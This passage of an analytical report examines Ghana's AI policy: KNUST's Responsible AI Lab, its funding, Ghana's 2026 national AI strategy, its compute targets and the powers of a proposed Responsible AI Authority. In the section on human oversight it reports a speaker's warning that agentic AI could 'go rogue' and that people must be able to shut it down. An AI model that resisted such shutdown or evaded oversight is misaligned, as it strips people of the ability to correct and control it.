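Much of the work with schools and women comes under Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development (AI4SD), the French-funded programme that Kponyo leads at KNUST. News Ghana's *KNUST's One-Year-Old AI Project Is Already Treating Sick Crops and Dirty Water* reports AI and robotics clubs in 22 secondary schools, 14 of which entered a national contest in October 2025. The Innovation Spark's *This Week in StartupGhana #63* (2026) puts the number of clubs at 14, perhaps because someone confused the clubs with the contestants. SheCodes, a coding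 programme for women, runs at technical universities in Takoradi and Kumasi and, according to the newsletter, also at KNUST. Neither account gives the number of women who took part. A GhanaWeb post, *AI4SD Celebrates One Year Milestone in Accra*, says that an innovation contest attracted more than 250 proposals and gave seed funding to 30.

Kponyo also spoke at a residential course that the Data Protection Commission organised with GIZ for members of Parliament's communications committee. He presented RAIL's projects and called for a national strategy and an AI council. MyJoyOnline did not report how many members attended or whether the course affected their later work.

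Almost all these figures measure activity, and none shows how many club members went on to study engineering, how many women found technical jobs or how many of the 30 funded ideas became working businesses. Where graduates go matters especially if the aim is to build AI in Africa, because a student who trains in Kumasi and then moves to Toronto adds to Canada's workforce. At a conference at KNUST in October 2025, Kponyo urged African academics abroad to "come home so we build together", according to The Spectator's *Africa Must Not Surrender Its Humanity to Machines*.

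### Sign Talk and the stroke tests

RAIL developed the Sign Talk app under AI4SD to help patients with hearing impairments communicate with health workers. It could be very useful in an emergency, when a nurse who does not know sign language has to ask about pain or allergies, but it could also do harm if it mistranslated the answer. The published descriptions do not include an error rate or name a hospital that uses the app, so there is no evidence yet that it has improved care.

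In November 2026 Kponyo said KNUST researchers were testing AI on brain scans from Ghanaian patients to support stroke diagnosis in hospitals with few radiologists. He announced this at the opening of a winter school on AI in health care, which RAIL organised with DATAIA, the AI institute of Université Paris-Saclay. He said Ghana had about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, and that AI should assist doctors and nurses without replacing them.

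The tests could provide the missing evidence for building AI on African data. Many strokes are caused by a clot and others by bleeding, and a drug that dissolves clots can be dangerous for a patient who is bleeding. The researchers could report how often the software misses a stroke or confuses the two types, and whether training on Ghanaian scans reduces those mistakes. GhanaMma reported no results and did not say how many scans the team had used or where the models came from.

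### Who pays

The first grant from IDRC and GIZ set up RAIL, and AI4D has since moved into a second phase. RAIL hosted the planning workshop for that phase in Accra in February 2024. IDRC, GIZ, the British government, Google and the Gates Foundation took part, according to Responsible AI Lab's *RAIL KNUST HOSTS AI4D AFRICA PHASE 2 WORKSHOP*. The American aid agency USAID, which closed in 2025, also took part.

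AI4D reports a total commitment of £60 million, with ten labs and work in more than 36 countries, but does not give KNUST's share. The CAD 2.4 million listed on Kponyo's staff profile equals a little over 2 per cent of that total, and some of it probably came from GIZ's separate programme. RAIL therefore receives a small part of AI4D's funding, unless the profile omits a large grant.

The French funding is harder to confirm. *France backs Ghana's AI future with €12m investment at KNUST* (Boateng, 2026), written by an outside contributor to GhanaWeb, reported that the French Embassy, KNUST and Université Paris-Saclay had launched a second phase of AI4SD worth €12 million over three years. Other accounts from the same month contradict it. Ghana News Agency's *AI4SD Marks First Anniversary, showcases AI Innovation for Sustainable Dev't in Ghana* (2026) described an anniversary event and reported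 remarks by the French ambassador that closely match those in Boateng's article. According to KNUST, its Vice-Chancellor, Rita Akosua Dickson, spoke at the AI4SD conference in Kumasi of the project coming to an end and said "We must look toward the next phase". News Ghana reported that she asked funders to commit to a next phase.

Kponyo was still making the case after the national strategy's launch in April. At a conference in Paris, he said it would be a shame not to continue AI4SD, according to KNUST, and a French foreign ministry official said France was pleased "to have supported this initiative". Neither would have had much reason to speak that way if a new three-year phase had already begun. The €12 million is therefore unconfirmed, and the launch probably did not happen as Boateng described it. Even if the sum is right, KNUST would presumably have to share it with other institutions,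 and Boateng gives no breakdown. French cooperation continued through the Africa Forward clusters, which included the winter school.

Kponyo told the United Nations meeting that donor support was helpful but "not sustainable", and asked governments to pay for infrastructure, data, talent and computing power every year. Agyemang-Bonsu proposed negotiating technology transfers through trade agreements instead of relying on aid.

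Others at KNUST and in France defend the partnerships. At the winter school, Kwabena Biritwum Nyarko, KNUST's acting Pro Vice-Chancellor, described sovereignty as the capacity to build systems and protect Ghana's interests while working with others, and said it "does not mean technological isolation". Nathalie Nilsson-Thiello, who represented the French research ministry, said partnerships must be balanced and serve the priorities of both sides.

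Nyarko's definition is reasonable, and foreign money does not always mean foreign priorities. GIZ helped pay for the crop disease project, but the project dealt with Ghanaian crops and involved a Ghanaian ministry. The greater danger is that a funder stops paying before a tool is ready for use, as Dickson and Kponyo feared would happen with AI4SD.

The partnership's balance also depends on who owns its results. RAIL and DATAIA signed an agreement in Paris that covers joint research and the development of intellectual property, but KNUST's accounts of the signing do not specify who would own a model the two develop together. If the French partner held the rights to a stroke tool, a hospital in Kumasi might have to pay a licence fee for software trained on its own patients' scans.

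## Ghana's national AI strategy and the question of oversight, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, Kponyo told an expert consultation that Ghana lacked a clear AI strategy and faced problems with data infrastructure, skilled staff and governance. According to KNUST, he asked for a National AI Advisory Expert Group and a mechanism to oversee implementation. The strategy that President John Mahama launched in 2026 proposes measures similar to both.

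### From the first workshops to the launch

The government had probably already started on a strategy before the March 2022 speech that KNUST presents as the call for one. The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, dates its first workshop to the same month, when a steering committee defined the mission and vision. Further workshops with public bodies ran from May to October 2022, and the team interviewed about 40 people from government, universities, business and civil society.

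The first draft covered 2023 to 2033. *Ghana National AI Strategy*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as "enacted" in October 2023. This is misleading because Cabinet did not approve a strategy until 2026.

Ghana changed government in January 2025, and Kponyo led a review of the draft that year. In April he presented it at a high-level consultation, where he called the work a "sacred duty". At a second meeting, in Kumasi, he proposed an "AI-ready Ghana" training programme and announced plans for a Responsible AI Office to ensure compliance with ethical standards. At a session for the judiciary, legal experts warned about bias and unregulated deployment, and Kponyo assured them the plan would respect constitutional values. In July the ministry and the UN Development Programme held a three-day residential AI course for ministers and senior officials, as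 UNDP (2025) announced.

Cabinet approved the strategy in late February 2026, judging by remarks from the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, in Citi Newsroom (2026). It also approved $250 million for a national AI computing centre, according to ISD's *Ghana Approves $250 Million AI Centre, Strategy Launch Set for April*. At the launch in Accra on 24 April, Mahama added $20 million for short- and medium-term implementation, Nutsugah (2026) reported in *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy*.

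### How much of the strategy is Kponyo's?

Much of the strategy's structure predates the 2025 review. According to AGORA's machine-generated summary, the earlier draft proposed a Responsible AI Office and covered education, digital infrastructure, data governance and the public sector. The final version calls the office an Authority but still uses the old name in several places.

The final text also keeps some old dates. One version of the vision statement is still set for 2033, as is a target to train a million young people under "AI Ready Ghana", the programme Kponyo proposed in Kumasi. The date suggests that the programme was already in the earlier draft and that he was presenting an existing proposal, although he or RAIL may also have contributed to that draft.

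Other passages are newer. The strategy calls for a private lab in Ghana to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It compares this lab to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its first model after October 2023. It also proposes GhanaChat, a language model for civil servants. This idea is unlikely to have come from the 2022 workshops, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

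The acknowledgements credit The Future Society, a non-profit, with leading the policy analysis. They also thank KNUST and RAIL, alongside five other academic institutions, and IEAI, Kponyo's partner in Munich. Another passage gives RAIL a larger role, listing it with The Future Society and the Ghanaian company MinoHealth as the three organisations that facilitated the work. Two of RAIL's funders, FAIR Forward and the British government, supported the project. The acknowledgements name institutions rather than individual experts, so the absence of Kponyo's name is little evidence that he was not involved.

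The strategy recommends giving developers free tools to assess their own systems. Its examples come from the European Union, Denmark and Singapore, and do not include FACETS, the scorecard from Kponyo's own lab. This omission is more telling, because he would probably have included FACETS if he had controlled the drafting. The evidence supports a significant role for him as an early advocate and as the draft's main presenter in 2025, but KNUST's phrase "consistent intellectual force" overstates his contribution.

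### The pillars and the computing target

The strategy has eight pillars: AI education, jobs for young people, digital infrastructure, data access and governance, a stronger AI community, adoption in key sectors, applied research, and AI in the public sector. A National AI Fund would start with 5 billion cedis for 2025 to 2030 and grow to 15 billion for the following five years. The government hopes to attract 200 billion cedis of private investment by 2035.

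The strategy calls for Ghana to have datasets totalling a trillion tokens (the words or parts of words that language models process) by 2030, a target in line with Kponyo's argument for African data. That is more than ten thousand times the size of Isaac Wiafe's speech dataset, whose 5,000 hours of recordings would contain roughly 45 million words at an ordinary speaking pace.

The computing target is even less realistic. The strategy calls for a national capacity of 10²¹ operations per second by 2027, rising by half an order of magnitude (roughly tripling) each year. Eight such increases give 10²⁵ by 2035, so the arithmetic is consistent.

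A B200, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training models. It is faster with less precise numbers, and the strategy does not specify a format. The table assumes that each chip costs $35,000 and that Ghana spends the computing centre's whole budget on chips, leaving nothing for buildings, networking or power.

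| Number format | B200 chips needed for the 2027 target | Share of the target that $250 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 444,000 | 1.6% |
| 8-bit | 222,000 | 3.2% |
| 4-bit | 111,000 | 6.4% |

At 16-bit precision, the chips alone would cost about $15.6 billion, most of the roughly $18 billion in private investment the government hopes to attract by 2035. They would also need perhaps 650 megawatts, about a sixth of Ghana's peak electricity demand. Fewer chips would be needed if they were newer, but each would cost more. Private data centres count towards the target alongside the national centre, but private companies would have to supply nearly all of it within about a year.

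The 2035 figure is equivalent to 4.4 billion B200s. To power this growth, the strategy calls for Ghana's energy capacity to rise by between half and one order of magnitude every year. Even the lower rate would multiply capacity by 10,000 from 2027 to 2035, leaving Ghana with several times the world's current generating capacity. The strategy also defines an AGI lab as one with access to more than 10¹⁰ "compute", but gives no unit. If the unit is operations per second, an ordinary phone exceeds this threshold.

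No published source links Kponyo to these figures, and someone may have added them after the April consultations. But an engineer could have found the errors in a few minutes, and if Kponyo deserves credit for the review, he also shares some responsibility for the errors it missed.

### The Responsible AI Authority

The strategy recommends that the government establish the Responsible AI Authority within the first year. Its main task would be to carry out the strategy by coordinating ministries, companies, universities and civil society. It would review progress every quarter, draw up budgets and identify who is responsible for each task. It would also prepare an agenda for new laws and for aligning regulators' rules, and represent Ghana in international discussions. The Data Protection Commission could host the authority at first. The government would evaluate the authority over three years,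 with the aim of making it a full commission.

These duties mainly involve coordination. The strategy does not give the Authority power to inspect a company's AI system, order changes or impose a fine. If a bank's software wrongly refused loans to people from northern Ghana, the Authority could note the problem in its quarterly review and propose a law, but it could not make the bank stop. The action plan assigns the ministry, the Data Protection Commission and legal advisers to develop tools for auditing and certifying AI systems. It also recommends a "soft guideline-based regulatory approach" to avoid stifling innovation, a concern Kponyo had raised in Kigali.

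The strategy promises an "independent, well-resourced" body, but includes no budget for it, no procedure for appointing its head and no protection against dismissal. It cites as models Singapore's National AI Office, Egypt's National AI Council and the United Kingdom's Office for AI, all of which were part of government. The Authority would also have to promote AI while guarding against its harms. Officials whose success depends on wider adoption may hesitate to tell a ministry to withdraw a faulty system.

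The action plan also proposes a National AI Office under the ministry. The office would coordinate AI policy and produce annual plans, which overlaps heavily with the Authority's work. It would also have a legal mandate covering incident reports and oversight of which AI systems qualify for use. If the office and the Authority are separate, the office has the stronger powers and sits under the minister. If they are the same body, the strategy describes it as both independent and part of a ministry.

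### Human oversight and the power to shut AI down

On 15 October 2025, between the consultations and the launch, Kponyo told a conference at KNUST that "Africa must not surrender its humanity to machines in the name of progress", The Spectator reported. He objected to countries appointing agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as cabinet ministers. A month earlier, Albania had named a virtual assistant called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement.

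He said AI needs guardrails so that it does not "pose an existential threat to humanity", and that people must be able to "pull the plug should an agentic AI go rogue". The Spectator did not report how he thought such a threat might arise or who should have the power to shut a system down. Officials can shut down a system in time only if someone is watching it closely enough to notice the fault, and they may be reluctant to do so if no remaining staff can do the work by hand.

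A dispute at the port of Tema shows how human oversight can exist and still work badly. In February 2026 the Ghana Revenue Authority introduced Publican AI, software that checks the declared value of imports. Monthly customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026), but traders could not find out how the system reached its valuations. Humans made the final decision, but they worked much more slowly than the software. Appeals went to a secretariat in Accra that met twice a week, so an importer whose goods were flagged on a Monday waited until Thursday for a hearing. Freight companies went on strike in April.

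Kponyo's speech is consistent with his earlier preference for self-regulation, because a developer can provide human oversight without an outside regulator by testing its own agent, monitoring it and keeping a shutdown switch. His 2022 proposal is also compatible with self-regulation, since a mechanism to oversee a national strategy checks whether the government keeps its promises, not whether a company's product is safe.

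The Responsible AI Office he announced in April 2025 is harder to reconcile with what he said in Kigali. According to KNUST's account, the office would ensure compliance with ethical standards, which would make developers answerable to an external body. He could argue that two years of consultation had given lawmakers the understanding he wanted them to have first. But he had also objected to outside regulation itself, so this looks like a partial change of mind. How far it goes depends on whether he would let the office stop a product or penalise its developer, which KNUST's account does not cover.

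### The critics and the government's reply

Within days of the launch, Desmond Israel, who runs an information security consultancy, called parts of the strategy a "mechanical revision" of the earlier draft. Business Day Ghana's *Ghana's National AI Strategy Faces Questions Over Consistency, Governance Clarity* (2026) reports his objections to the leftover 2033 dates, the overlapping institutions and the reliance on consultations from 2022. He asked whether the government had held any new consultations. KNUST's account of April 2025 shows that it had, but the strategy's methodology section leaves them out. Readers cannot tell what the judges, academics and others Kponyo met in 2025 asked for, or whether the government listened.

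Hector Dotse, a cybersecurity specialist, praised the plan's data target and its frank account of Ghana's weaknesses. He was more concerned about three decisions the government had put off: how to raise the 200 billion cedis, which model of regulation to follow, and what principles should guide technology purchases. The last decision is urgent because Ghana could commit to one supplier's chips and software before it has decided how much control it wants to keep.

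Emmanuel Owusu-Kyereko, an adviser on AI governance, welcomed the launch but wanted the Authority to have a legal mandate, enforcement powers and independent funding. "An AI governance office without enforcement authority is a research centre," he wrote in *National AI Strategy; Does Ghana understand what it just committed to?* (Citi Newsroom, 2026). He also asked who would be responsible if an AI system made a wrong diagnosis at a district hospital. Haruna Iddrisu had raised much the same question in 2023, and the strategy does not answer it.

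Not all companies share Kponyo's fear of outside rules. The main American business group in Ghana asked for clearer rules after the launch, according to NewsGhana's *AmCham Presses For Clearer AI Rules, Minister Wants Results*. A firm deciding whether to invest may prefer a strict rule it can plan for over a vague one that officials might later tighten.

The government responded to doubts about delivery by promising a further document, the National AI Delivery Framework. Buetey reported in *Nat'l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* at the end of July 2026 that it will set annual milestones over ten years. These would make it easier to see when a ministry falls behind, but they would not settle the Authority's powers. They could also preserve bad targets unless someone corrects the computing figures first. The ten-year period is hard to reconcile with the strategy's own action plan, which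 recommends cutting implementation to five years.

### What exists by December 2026

The government does not appear to have announced a founding law, a head or a budget for the Authority. The deadline is April 2027 if the "first year" began with the launch, but it has already passed if that year was 2025, the first year of the strategy.

The available money may not help the Authority much. In April 2026 Mahama allocated $20 million to implementing the strategy. Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026) reports that in October George described the $20 million as seed funding for an AI fund. If all of it goes to the fund, it will cover less than a twentieth of the planned 5 billion cedis and leave nothing for the Authority.

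The computing centre is also at an early stage. George said in October that the government was still arranging to buy the equipment and that the first phase would be ready in two years, according to Ghanamma's *Phase I of Ghana's AI data centre to be completed* (2026). The centre will therefore probably open after the 2027 deadline for the computing target. GhanaChat is also still a plan. George said analysts in ministers' offices were entering classified material into ChatGPT and Claude, and admitted that the Ghanaian model would be weaker than either at first.

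Two bills could give Ghana enforceable rules on AI. The ministry expected to put an Emerging Technologies Bill before Parliament in 2026, according to Appiah's *Gov't to lay Emerging Technologies Bill before Parliament in 2026* (2025). In March 2026 George announced a Data Protection Bill covering AI systems, automated decisions and deepfakes, as Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana to Regulate AI and Deepfakes Under New Data Protection Bill* (2026) reports. There is no clear evidence that Parliament has passed either bill. George said in October that Ghana had passed a law on data residency, which concerns where organisations may keep data, but Ghanamma's report does not say whether it was part of the Data Protection Bill.

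RAIL has a role in the plans but little power. In its account of the launch, Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations (2026) named the lab, GIZ and two UN agencies as implementation partners. The action plan lists RAIL among the bodies that should help establish the National AI Office and write a detailed implementation plan. Neither document gives Kponyo a post, and the government does not appear to have announced one since.
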